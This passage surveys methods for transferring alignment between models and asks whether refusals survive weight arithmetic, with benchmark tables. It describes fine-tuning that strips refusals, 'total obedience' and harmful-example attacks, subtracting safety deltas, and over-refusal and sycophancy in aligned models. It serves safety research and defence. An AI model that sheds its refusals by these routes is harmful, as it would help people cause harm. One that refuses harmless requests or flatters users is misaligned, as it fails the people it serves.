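Researchers can't add a delta directly to a model with a different architecture, but they can use a small model's log-probability shift to score text that a larger model writes. This works for a 1.5B model and a 7B model, for example, if they share a vocabulary, because both then assign a probability to every possible next token. Emulated fine-tuning applies the shift while generating text, which requires running three models at once. Training the larger model on the shift takes extra compute once, and the trained model then runs alone.

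### Matching the shift on existing text

Zhu and colleagues proposed Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization (WSPO) in 2024 and published it at the ICLR conference in 2025. It trains the larger model to reproduce the small model's shift on a fixed set of prompts and answers. If s is the shift of the small pair, and s′ is the larger model's log-probability minus that of its own starting checkpoint, the loss is in essence the squared gap

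((β′/β) · s′(x, y) − s(x, y))².

The ratio β′/β sets how strongly the small model's alignment is applied. With a ratio of 1, training targets the same shift as in the small model, and with a ratio of 0.5, it targets twice that shift. The team chooses the ratio directly, so it doesn't need to know β.

This stage needs no preference labels, because the small model's shift already reflects them. The answers don't have to be good either. Zhu and colleagues also trained on the rejected answers from preference pairs. If alignment made the small model less likely to give such an answer, training makes the larger model less likely to give it too.

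The loss usually can't reach zero for every answer. In the earlier two-token example, alignment moved the small model's probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4, which are shifts of +0.18 and −0.22. A stronger model that starts at 0.8 and 0.2 would need probabilities of 0.96 and 0.16 to match both shifts, which add up to 1.12 instead of 1. The optimum of KL-penalised training subtracts log 1.12 from both shifts, which gives 0.857 and 0.143. The squared gap leaves out that constant, so training can only match the shifts approximately.

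The main experiment used an aligned Qwen2 1.5B as the source of the shift and Qwen2-7B-Instruct as the target. The target model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 39.7% to 49.6%. The model also reached a length-controlled win rate of 47.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 7.33 on MT-Bench. All three benchmarks use a language model as the judge. Zhu and colleagues compared WSPO with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and repeated the experiment with a 1B Llama source and an 8B Llama target.

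The WSPO paper reports that its method takes far less training time than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. But WSPO needs a small model that has already been aligned, so a fair comparison should also count the time spent aligning it. The paper acknowledges that the loss was not designed with safety or honesty in mind.

### Scoring the larger model's own answers

WSPO learns from text that already exists, which may differ from what the larger model would write. Feng and colleagues use the larger model's own answers instead. Their method, Direct On-Policy Distillation (Direct-OPD), dates from July 2026. The model in training is the student, and the small model after reinforcement learning is the teacher. In its ideal form, the method maximises the average, over the student's own answers, of

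s(x, y) − (β′/β) · s′(x, y).

This is the WSPO gap with its sign reversed and without the square. At the optimum, it is the same for all answers to a given prompt but need not be zero, so the missing constant is no longer a problem.

In practice, training works one token at a time.

1. The student writes four answers to each mathematics problem, and each answer stops after at most 2,048 tokens.
2. At every position in an answer, the method takes the 16 next tokens to which the student gives the highest probabilities.
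3. The small model's two checkpoints read the same text up to that position. The log-probability after reinforcement learning minus the log-probability before it is the token's reward.
4. The method multiplies each reward by the student's own probability for that token, rescaled over the 16 candidates. It uses the result as the strength of the push towards the token or away from it.
5. A KL penalty pulls the student back towards its starting checkpoint.

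Suppose the student gives "wait" a probability of 0.3, and reinforcement learning had raised that token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 in the small model. The reward is +0.69, and multiplying it by the student's probability gives a push of +0.21. The student gives "so" a probability of 0.6, and the small model's probability for it had fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, so the reward is −0.22 and the push is −0.13. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards would score the finished answer once, while this method produces 16 scores at each position and never checks whether the answer is right.

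The token-by-token version only approximates the ideal one, because it scores each token by its own shift, regardless of the text that token leads to. Decoding-time realignment has the same limitation.

The reward identity is also only a loose guide here, because it assumes that the small model was trained with a KL penalty, and Feng and colleagues set that penalty to zero in their own reinforcement learning runs. For those models, the shift records what training encouraged, and β′/β is just a setting to tune.

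### Results on competition mathematics

The main source pair was R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, the same model after reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Model | AIME 2024 before | After | AIME 2025 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, reinforcement learning | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Direct-OPD | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
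| Qwen3-4B, Direct-OPD | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| R1-Distill-7B, Direct-OPD | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |

Two of the students were already better than the teacher, and both improved. Stronger students gained less on AIME 2024, but they also had fewer errors to remove. Direct-OPD removed 19% of the errors of Qwen3-1.7B, 15% of those of R1-Distill-7B and 19% of those of Qwen3-4B, so these three models show no sign that the signal gets weaker for stronger students. Five points is only one and a half problems on each year's test, but every student gained in both years.

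Ordinary on-policy distillation, which trains the student to imitate the teacher, had the opposite effect. It lowered R1-Distill-7B from 56.7% to about 50%, close to the teacher's own score. Suppose the student gives the right token a probability of 0.9, and training raised the teacher's probability for that token from 0.5 to 0.6. Imitation would lower the student's probability to 0.6, while applying the shift at full strength would multiply the student's odds by 1.5 and raise its probability to 0.93.

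A second source pair, Nemotron-1.5B and its successor QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B, was trained on different data with a different recipe. Training on this pair's log-probability shift raised Qwen3-1.7B from 48.3% to 59.0% on AIME 2024 and R1-Distill-7B from 56.3% to 61.2%. Both students finished far below the teacher, QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B, which scored 72.5%. A better teacher didn't produce a much better student, which makes sense if the student receives only the change. The teacher had gained 10.7 points from its reinforcement learning, the same as Qwen3-1.7B gained from the shift.

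Feng and colleagues also applied the two shifts to Qwen3-1.7B one after the other and report that the gains accumulated. They describe the method as working across model families, but R1-Distill-7B and the Nemotron models were built on earlier Qwen models, so all the students and teachers are related.

### Larger students and a mid-training checkpoint

*Waypoint-OPD*, from a team at Alibaba, tests Direct-OPD on larger students. The team trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, once for mathematics and once for programming, and transferred the log-probability shift from each run to three larger Qwen3 models. The mathematics scores are averages over seven competition sets, and the programming scores over five evaluations. The last column shows Direct-OPD with an added filter.

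| Subject and student | Before | Imitation | Direct-OPD | Direct-OPD with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 8B | 26.0 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| Mathematics, 14B | 27.3 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, 30B-A3B | 28.0 | 51.2 | 56.0 | 57.9 |
| Programming, 8B | 41.0 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| Programming, 14B | 47.7 | 51.7 | 56.3 | 57.8 |
| Programming, 30B-A3B | 50.3 | 51.9 | 56.4 | 57.5 |

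Training raised the 4B teacher's score from 24.8% to 56.1% in mathematics and from 37.6% to 55.4% in programming. In mathematics, the students started barely ahead of the untrained teacher and far behind the trained one, so they had much to gain from imitation. Direct-OPD still did better than imitation in all six comparisons, by 1.4 to 6.7 points. These results, from a separate team, confirm the advantage and suggest that it isn't limited to students that already outperform their teacher.

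But all the students scored within about three points of the 4B teacher, even with the filter. A 14B model trained directly with reinforcement learning might have scored much higher. The comparison doesn't include such a model, so we can't tell how much the students lost by learning from the shift instead.

The filter deals with information that the start and end of a training run can hide. Suppose a token's probability in the teacher rose from 10% to 40% in the first half of the run and then fell back to 20%. The overall shift is +0.69, the same as for a token that rose steadily to 20%. With a third checkpoint from the middle of the run, the method can separate the two halves:

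s = s(early) + s(late) = 1.39 − 0.69.

At each position, the method takes the early and late shifts across the student's 16 most likely tokens, subtracts the average shift from each, and measures the cosine between them, giving more weight to tokens the student is more likely to choose. If the cosine is positive, the method multiplies the overall shift by it. If the cosine is zero or negative, the method ignores the position. A final rescaling keeps the average strength of the signal steady between batches. The only extra computation during the transfer is running one more small checkpoint.

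The filter added 1.6 to 2.2 points in mathematics and 1.2 to 2.7 in programming. Removing the filter or shuffling it between positions lowered mathematics scores, so its benefit depends on ignoring the right positions. The team chose each student's best checkpoint by its accuracy on AIME 2024, one of the seven mathematics tests. Without that test, the 8B student's mathematics gain from the filter is 2.3 points instead of 2.2.

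A reversal isn't always a mistake, since the second half of a run may correct an overshoot in the first. The paper acknowledges that agreement between the two halves doesn't guarantee a useful signal. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) also proposes training on only part of the signal, by selecting which tokens to supervise.

### The cost, including the small model's training

The headline figure for Direct-OPD is about four hours on eight A100 processors, or 32 GPU-hours. This covers only the transfer. Feng and colleagues also measured the full cost in an experiment where they trained the small model themselves. Running 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-1.5B took about 160 hours on 32 A100s, and the same number of steps on R1-Distill-7B took about 320 hours. Assuming the same hardware for both, the totals are

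- direct training of the 7B model: 10,240 GPU-hours
- training of the 1.5B model, then transfer: 5,120 + 32 = 5,152 GPU-hours.

The method therefore saves about half if someone has to train the small model first, and more than 99% if a suitable pair is already public or has already been used for another student, so it is most useful when several models can use one pair.

In this experiment, the team transferred the shift from five checkpoints of the small model's run, saved at steps 300 to 1,500. For the same number of reinforcement learning steps, the 7B student was more accurate with the transferred shift than with direct training. Later checkpoints transferred better than the one from step 300, which contained a weaker shift. In a second comparison, a shift from 100 steps on Qwen3-1.7B brought Qwen3-4B to 63.5% on AIME 2025, the same as direct training of the 4B model. But matching the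 number of steps doesn't show how accurate the larger model would become with a longer run.

Feng and colleagues also compare their 1.7B result with Polaris, a project that reached a similar score by running reinforcement learning directly on Qwen3-1.7B for at least a week on 32 A100s. This comparison is less convincing because the four hours leave out the training of JustRL-1.5B, which is almost as large as the student. A team starting without the pair would save much less than the figures suggest.

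### When the shift is a poor guide

The shift is least reliable on text to which both small checkpoints assign low probability. If a token's probability rises from one in a million before reinforcement learning to three in a million after it, the shift is +1.10. A rise from 20% to 40% gives a smaller shift, +0.69, even though the change from one to three in a million may be an accident of training. A student trained with a weak KL penalty can drift towards text where these accidental shifts are large, while one trained with a strong penalty hardly learns from the shift.

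A higher reward from the shift doesn't reliably mean higher accuracy. Feng and colleagues trained students with different KL coefficients and tracked reward and accuracy. For one pair of small model and student, the run with the larger reward had worse accuracy, but for another pair, reward and accuracy rose together. A team therefore can't use the reward alone to decide when to stop training.

The best coefficient also differed between pairs, partly because the scale of the shift varies with the small model's training. The fixed coefficients in their experiments ranged from 0.8 to 2. As an alternative, they adjust the coefficient during training, raising it by 1% when the average reward in a batch is positive and lowering it by 1% when the average is negative, within limits of 0.5 and 2.5.

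A short calculation helps explain why zero is a reasonable target. If the student wrote exactly like the small model before reinforcement learning, the average of s over its answers would be

average of (log π₁ − log π₀) under π₀ = −KL(π₀ ‖ π₁),

which can't be positive. If it wrote exactly like the small model after reinforcement learning, the average would be KL(π₁ ‖ π₀), which can't be negative. An average near zero therefore suggests that the student's text lies somewhere between the two, where both checkpoints can judge it. The target is still a rule of thumb. It doesn't identify the point of highest accuracy, and the method computes the average from only 16 tokens at each position.

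Training on longer answers produced a smaller improvement. Qwen3-1.7B started with an average accuracy of about 42.6% on the two AIME tests. After 40 steps, it reached 48.8% when training answers were cut off at 2,000 tokens, but only 45.6% when they were cut off at 6,000, about half the gain. Yet the student trained with the 6,000-token cutoff had moved further in the direction of the small model's shift. Feng and colleagues suggest that the small models follow the student's reasoning less well as an answer gets longer, so the late part of the signal is large but unreliable. They call this one plausible explanation, and it fits the mismatch between reward and accuracy.

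The effect of training on answers cut off at 2,000 tokens extended well past that length. On fixed answers about 16,000 tokens long, the trained student favoured the teacher's choices more than the untrained student did, including well beyond the first 2,000 tokens. Very short training answers didn't help consistently, so the length needs tuning too.

The transfer itself needs no answer checker, but both teams used tests with known answers to see which settings or checkpoints worked. Those tests cover mathematics and programming, so they provide no evidence about harmlessness or honesty. Transferring those qualities could also be harder to monitor. On the AIME, a team can see accuracy fall while the reward rises, but no test shows as clearly whether a model has become more honest.

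### Image and video models

The same idea works outside text. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and Gong, September 2026) introduces AlignGraft, which transfers the effect of alignment between image generators of different sizes. Despite its name, AlignGraft is closer to emulated fine-tuning than to grafting, because it combines the models' outputs without training the larger model or otherwise changing its weights.

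A flow model makes an image by starting from random noise and changing it over a few dozen steps. At each step, the network computes a velocity, which gives the direction and size of the change. AlignGraft adds the difference between the small model's velocities before and after alignment to the velocity of the larger model:

v = v′₀ + w(v₁ − v₀).

Here v′₀ belongs to the larger model, v₀ and v₁ belong to the small pair, and w sets the strength, as β/β′ does in the text methods.

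This addition corresponds to the log-probability shift because of how flow models relate velocity to probability. If z is the noisy image and t is the noise level, which falls from 1 to 0, then

∇ log p(z) = −(z + (1 − t)v) / t,

where ∇ log p is the direction in which log-probability rises fastest. Subtracting this equation for the two small checkpoints removes z and leaves

∇(log p₁ − log p₀) = −((1 − t)/t)(v₁ − v₀).

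The left side is the gradient of the log-probability shift. Converting it back into a velocity for the larger model cancels the factor containing t, so the difference can be added unchanged. The result is exact at each noise level, but adjusting every noise level separately isn't the same as adjusting the distribution of finished images. Similarly, in text, adjusting each token separately isn't the same as adjusting the distribution of whole answers. The method also relies on the small pair being accurate on the larger model's noisy images.

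The main tests used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2.5B parameters) as the source and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (8B) as the target. One source model had been trained on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

| GenEval score | Overall | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before alignment | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
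| Small model after alignment | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Larger model | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Larger model with AlignGraft | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The larger model gained 0.22, but the small aligned model still scored higher overall, so anyone who cares only about this score could use the small one. The case for AlignGraft is that the larger model's images are better in other ways. A second source supports this. With a shift learned from a model of human preferences, the larger model did better than the small aligned one on three of the four quality measures.

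The method also worked between FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1-Krea, two image models of equal size with separate post-training. The target recovered 70% of the source's gain on a preference score. On the video model Wan, moving a shift from a 1.3B version to a 14B version raised the 14B model's score on the same measure from 0.229 to 0.284, about as much as the small model had gained. The Wan sources were trained without a KL penalty, so the shift was again useful even though the reward identity didn't strictly hold.

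As with text, applying the shift too strongly makes the results worse. Xie and colleagues tried values of w from 0.5 to 8, and most scores rose and then fell. The preference and composition scores peaked at values between about 2 and 4. Beyond that, the preference shift gave images gaudy, oversaturated colours, and the GenEval shift put objects on a plain white background. The original reward apparently favoured these shortcuts, which are easier to notice in a picture than their equivalents would be in a long mathematical argument.

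### How the requirements compare with grafting

| Requirement | Grafting | Training on the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the source pair | All the weights | Probabilities for chosen tokens, in practice usually from open weights |
| Access to the target | Weights of a matching shape | Weights of any shape, and the hardware to train them |
| Tokens | The same numbering, unless the vocabulary tables are left out | A shared vocabulary |
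| Computing | Almost none, plus trials of λ | About 32 GPU-hours for Direct-OPD on models up to 7B, plus trials of the settings |
| What the target receives | A change in weights, whose effect depends on the target's own network | The small model's change in preference, applied to the target's own text |

Grafting is the obvious method to try first when the models match, because little is lost if it fails. Training on the shift is mainly for target models of a different size or architecture. For image models, the counterpart to a shared vocabulary is a shared compressed representation of images, which AlignGraft requires of all three models.

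If a developer publishes only the finished assistant, neither method can use it directly, because both need the models from before and after training. Training a new small pair solves this problem for the log-probability shift, but grafting a weight difference requires a pair with the same architecture as the target.

Subtracting the starting checkpoint removes weaknesses the small model already had, but not bad habits that training introduced. If reinforcement learning taught the small model to pad its answers, the shift rewards padding in the larger model too.

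The student's training also depends on how well the small models can interpret what it writes. Most size gaps tested so far are modest, such as 1.5B to 7B and 4B to 14B. The 30B-A3B model has more weights than the other students, but uses only about three billion of them for each token. If the small models can't interpret a student's arguments at all, the problems that Feng and colleagues found late in long answers might begin much earlier.

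## Do refusals and other safety behaviour survive weight arithmetic?

A model can keep nearly all its measured ability while losing much of its habit of refusing harmful requests. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, went from 78.3% to 78.1%, and its MMLU score from 63.1% to 62.8%. On DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, its share of unsafe answers rose from 11.3% to 28.3%. A high instruction-following score is therefore weak evidence that a grafted model still refuses harmful requests, and so is a high score from a reward model that grades answers to ordinary requests.

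Unsafe-answer rates can mislead too, because a model that refuses everything or writes gibberish gets a perfect score. We also need to know how often the model refuses harmless requests and whether its answers are readable. We need to test honesty separately, because a model can refuse every dangerous request and still agree with a user's mistaken opinion.

### Adding a safety vector after fine-tuning

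Fine-tuning often weakens refusals even when the training data are harmless. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) proposed RESTA, which repairs the fine-tuned model by adding a safety vector to its weights.

The obvious candidate for that vector is the delta from the base model to the assistant, but it mixes safety with helpfulness because post-training usually teaches both. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead trained a copy of the assistant to comply with harmful requests, then subtracted the copy from the original:

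δ = θ₁ − θ_harmful.

Both models can hold a conversation, so the subtraction should leave mostly the difference in safety. Suppose that fine-tuning on a task makes a useful change T but also moves the weights backwards along δ by some amount d. Adding the vector with coefficient λ then gives

θ_task + λδ = θ₁ + T − (d − λ)δ.

If λ equals d, the damage disappears and the useful change stays. In practice nobody knows d, and the real damage may not lie along δ. The team used λ = 0.5 throughout.

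They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on each of five datasets, once with LoRA and once updating all the weights. Three datasets contained general instructions, in Chinese, Hindi and English, and the other two covered programming and mathematics. GPT-4 judged the answers to four sets of harmful questions. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over the five fine-tuning datasets.

| Test | Original assistant | LoRA fine-tuning | With safety vector | Full fine-tuning | With safety vector |
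|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 2.2 | 33.6 | 13.2 | 22.2 | 4.7 |
| HarmfulQA | 1.5 | 18.2 | 5.9 | 10.6 | 1.5 |
| AdversarialQA | 1.5 | 29.7 | 10.3 | 12.0 | 2.6 |
| DangerousQA | 1.5 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 0.7 |

The vector repaired most of the damage, especially after full fine-tuning. Some LoRA results were much weaker than the average, though. The model fine-tuned on programming still gave unsafe answers to 21% of the CatQA questions, down from 46%. CatQA is also the least independent test, because the team trained the harmful copy on questions from it. HarmfulQA covers different topics and shows a similar improvement.

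The repair was less complete in other languages. On a Vietnamese version of CatQA, the vector lowered the share of unsafe answers given by fully fine-tuned models from 45% to 24%, compared with 10% for the original assistant. All these rates may be somewhat too low, because GPT-4's content filter blocked the grading of some answers and the team excluded them.

With RESTA, task scores fell by an average of only 0.8 points after LoRA fine-tuning and by less than 0.1 after full fine-tuning. However, Bhardwaj and colleagues did not report on needless refusals, which a coefficient larger than d could plausibly cause.

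### Merging back towards the original assistant

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, use a simpler repair that needs neither a harmful copy nor safety data. Like ElChat's merging step, it averages the trained model with the assistant it came from, which scales down the fine-tuning:

θ_merged = θ₁ + w(θ_task − θ₁).

The team tested this on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B assistants, each fine-tuned for reasoning, medical advice, programming and tool use. Merging often brought the rate of unsafe answers close to the original assistant's, while task performance held steady or improved. It also restored much of the instruction following that Llama 3 had lost in fine-tuning. The team chose w by task performance on a validation set. The safety tests used only direct harmful requests, so the results don't cover jailbreaks,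 which are prompts written to get around refusals.

Merging the two models is useful only if it reduces unsafe answers faster than it reduces the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. If both changed linearly between the two models, keeping 70% of the fine-tuning would keep 70% of the accuracy gain and 70% of the increase in unsafe answers.

Djuhera and colleagues tested a version of this merge, along with RESTA and their own method, SafeMERGE. The table gives their results for models fine-tuned on GSM8K, with accuracy first and the share of unsafe DirectHarm answers second, both in percent.

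| Assistant | Original | Fine-tuned | RESTA | Merge with original | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 24.9 / 7.5 | 25.9 / 9.5 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 74.2 / 11.9 | 77.1 / 13.5 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 60.7 / 18.8 | 69.3 / 17.4 | 72.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 56.3 / 18.3 | 65.7 / 17.7 | 78.4 / 10.1 |

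RESTA lost much more of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning here than in its own paper. It kept only 8% to 48% of that gain across all the models, including a second set fine-tuned on medical questions. On Qwen2.5 it lost nearly all the gain in mathematics and removed only about half of the added harm. Merging with the original assistant kept 50% to 93% of the gain. The merge beat the straight-line trade-off in all eight combinations of model and task, though only barely for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K. These comparisons come from a paper that proposes a competing method, and different settings could explain part of RESTA's poor results.

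SafeMERGE merges only some layers. For each layer, it takes the difference V between the assistant's and the base model's weights, and computes the cosine between the fine-tuning change ΔW and VVᵀΔW. A low cosine means that the change lies mostly outside the directions that post-training used. If the cosine is low, SafeMERGE mixes the layer's change with the same layer's change from a model trained on safety examples. Selecting layers this way worked far better than selecting them by distance, which cut Llama 3.1's GSM8K accuracy to 42.1%.

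The cosine test can't detect changes opposed to the safety direction, although Djuhera and colleagues describe it as catching both perpendicular and opposed changes. Reversing the sign of ΔW also reverses VVᵀΔW, so the cosine stays the same, and a change that exactly undid the safety training could pass. SafeMERGE has an advantage over the other two repairs because its safe model receives additional safety training, which probably explains how it made the Llama 3.1 and Qwen models safer than the original assistants. It is a good repair on these numbers, but it relies on more than the released assistant already contained.

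### Strengthening refusals before release

RESTA and merging work only if the person who fine-tuned the model wants to repair it. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead try to make refusals harder to remove. Their method, *LoX*, extrapolates the alignment delta as ExPO does, but only along the delta's strongest patterns.

1. For each weight matrix, subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's to get ΔW.
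2. Split ΔW into patterns by singular value decomposition, and sort them by strength.
3. Find the smallest number of patterns, k, that makes the base model about as safe as the aligned one when added to it.
4. Add those k patterns to the aligned model again, scaled by α.

In symbols,

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α U_k U_kᵀ ΔW,

where the columns of U_k are the output directions of the k strongest patterns. The main experiment used Llama 2 7B, which the team had aligned through DPO on 65,600 preference examples. Just six patterns per matrix were enough to restore safety. With α = 1.25, LoX made those patterns 2.25 times as strong as in the aligned model.

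The team then fine-tuned the model on various data and gave it 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o mini rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate is the percentage of answers rated 5, the most unsafe. The last column shows the result of mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data instead.

| Later fine-tuning | No defence | LoX | Safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11 | 0 | 0 |
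| Dolly (general instructions) | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 32 | 9 | 4 |
| Examples teaching total obedience | 84.3 | 42.3 | 14 |
| Harmful examples | 63 | 9 | 57 |

LoX helped in every case, and the model could still learn new tasks. Its GSM8K accuracy after fine-tuning was 36.5%, compared with 37.1% without LoX. Safety examples worked better than LoX in three of the five cases, but a developer who publishes the weights can't make anyone use those examples.

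The benefit was less reliable in other tests. On a version of Llama 2 aligned with only 22,500 examples, attack success after the obedience training was 81.3% with LoX and 69.3% without it. On two Mistral models, LoX lowered attack success after Alpaca training by only three points, to 77% and 66%. Results also varied greatly between runs. The 42.3% in the table is the average of 12%, 38% and 77%. In a test with more aggressive GSM8K training, the LoX model was no better than the undefended model after one or six passes through the data, and worse after two.

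Perin and colleagues give two explanations for LoX's success. The first is that fine-tuning erodes the strongest patterns in the alignment delta. They found that the ten strongest contained 39% of the delta's magnitude before GSM8K training, but only 22% of the combined change from alignment and fine-tuning afterwards. This doesn't establish erosion, because the percentage would also fall if fine-tuning left those patterns alone and changed the weights in other directions. The second explanation is that the aligned model is close to the edge of a safe region. They mapped attack success at nearby weights and found that extrapolation moves the model to a flatter area, where the same amount of fine-tuning no longer crosses the edge. The map covers only two directions in weight space, but this explanation fits the results better.

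The strengthened model was a worse assistant even before fine-tuning. On a five-point scale, its helpfulness fell from 2.08 to 1.79 and its factuality from 2.50 to 2.33. Sample refusals shrank to "No" and "None", and at α = 1.5 the model wrote broken sentences. Broken text doesn't count as a successful attack, so the safety score alone would not have revealed the problem. The paper doesn't test whether LoX makes a model refuse harmless requests, which is worth checking given how terse the refusals became.

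One of the paper's comparisons is close to a safety test of ExPO, because using all the patterns instead of the top six is ordinary extrapolation along the alignment delta. After the obedience training, the attack success rate was 84% without extrapolation and 51% with full extrapolation at α = 0.5. At α = 1 the rate was back to 85%, and at α = 1.25 the model's output broke down. Using six patterns at α = 0.5 raised the rate to 98%, while using 100 patterns at α = 1 gave the lowest rate, 7%. A developer therefore can't assume that more extrapolation makes a model refuse more reliably, or that a value of α that works for one number of patterns will work for another.

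We can't tell from these figures whether ExPO makes a model safer straight away. The aligned Llama 2 model already had an attack success rate of zero, so extrapolation couldn't lower it. The delta also covered training from a base model through DPO on helpfulness and harmlessness data, whereas Zheng and colleagues started from a supervised checkpoint and mostly used general preference data. Their released models still need to be tested on harmful requests and checked for needless refusals.

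### Merges that dilute safety

Merging can weaken safety by giving the alignment delta less weight. In an equal average of four models from one base, a delta found in only one of them is reduced to a quarter of its strength. The merges of up to twelve public models described earlier were evaluated on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, where such a loss would not show up.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measures dilution by mixing two assistants, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, each with its own base model in proportions from 10% to 90%. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell as the base model's share grew, then levelled off near the base model's own score. Scores on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%. Refusal training evidently removes little of that knowledge, so there is little for the base model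 to restore.

The paper argues that such merges add no new risk, because the base models are already public and any mixture is at least as safe as the base alone. The second claim is weaker than it looks, because a base model often fails to carry out requests of any kind, while a mixture might regain enough of the assistant's instruction-following to help with a harmful task and still lose some of its refusals. Tests of toxic text and hazardous knowledge don't measure that combination. The risk is worth taking seriously because the half-strength chat vector on Chinese-LLaMA left nearly half the answers to insult prompts unsafe.

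A specialised model may have no safety training to lose, in which case adding even a weakened alignment delta can help. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) interpolates between two deltas from the same base, one from training in medicine or finance and one from general post-training:

θ₀ + (1 − w)Δ_domain + wΔ_alignment.

On Llama 3 models, this made the specialist models substantially safer with little or no loss on tests of their subject. The sum resembles a chat vector with both deltas scaled down, so the result is fairly direct evidence that refusals can transfer to a model with different further training, though the experiment didn't test transfer to a newly pretrained base.

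Some failures are hard to see in an overall unsafe rate. *AlignMerge* (2025) compares merged models with a safety-trained expert on harmful prompts and on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and dangerous purposes. Plain merging produced a few answers that passed toxicity classifiers but had drifted from the expert's behaviour on the paper's other measures. The expert also had faults, such as refusing to discuss any scenario involving protests or security training, and a merged model that matched it perfectly would copy those refusals.

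Every method that controls safety with one coefficient, including RESTA, faces a conflict because too low a setting leaves harmful answers and too high a setting can cause needless refusals. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) reports that the merging methods of its time could not resolve this conflict. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* warns that people can also remove safety training by subtracting the same delta that restores it.

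### Separating one behaviour from the rest of a delta

RESTA gets a cleaner safety vector than the full alignment delta by comparing two versions of the same assistant. Contrastive weight steering goes further and subtracts two models with opposite training. Suppose that both training runs change the weights by C, because their examples share a format and subject, and that the behaviour itself adds B in one run and subtracts it in the other. Then

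(θ₀ + C + B) − (θ₀ + C − B) = 2B.

The shared change cancels, but any other difference between the two sets of examples remains, as with the reasoning vectors. If the sycophantic answers in one set are longer than the frank answers in the other, the vector will contain length as well as sycophancy. The subtraction also isolates sycophancy less well when the training runs are less symmetrical, and two runs rarely move the weights by exactly opposite amounts.

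Some evidence suggests that changing weights can control sycophancy without such a pair. Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, studied eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion weights. In ten, the behaviour depended on the strongest patterns of a single weight matrix. Weakening the main pattern made the model side with a mistaken user less often when it had to choose between fixed answers, and strengthening it had the opposite effect. The study edited a matrix directly instead of using the difference between two checkpoints, so it doesn't measure how much sycophancy a chat vector carries. But it shows that scaling a few strong patterns, as LoX does with a delta, can change more than refusals. Choosing between fixed answers is also a narrow test of honesty, which includes admitting uncertainty and not inventing facts.

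An ordinary alignment delta has no such cancellation. Llama 2-Chat's delta carried a tendency to answer in English along with refusals, and extrapolating the Zephyr delta made answers much longer. Deltas from recent assistants also contain mathematical skill and formatting habits. If the source model refuses too much or flatters its users, adding the delta does not filter that out. Farn and colleagues raise the same concern about merging, which can bring back the original assistant's biases along with its refusals.

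The effect on safety is least certain when a delta is transferred between releases, because neither Lin's nor Cao's team ran a safety benchmark on its Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 graft. An easy first test would be to run DirectHarm and a set of harmless but alarming-sounding requests on the graft and both official assistants, since all the weights are public.
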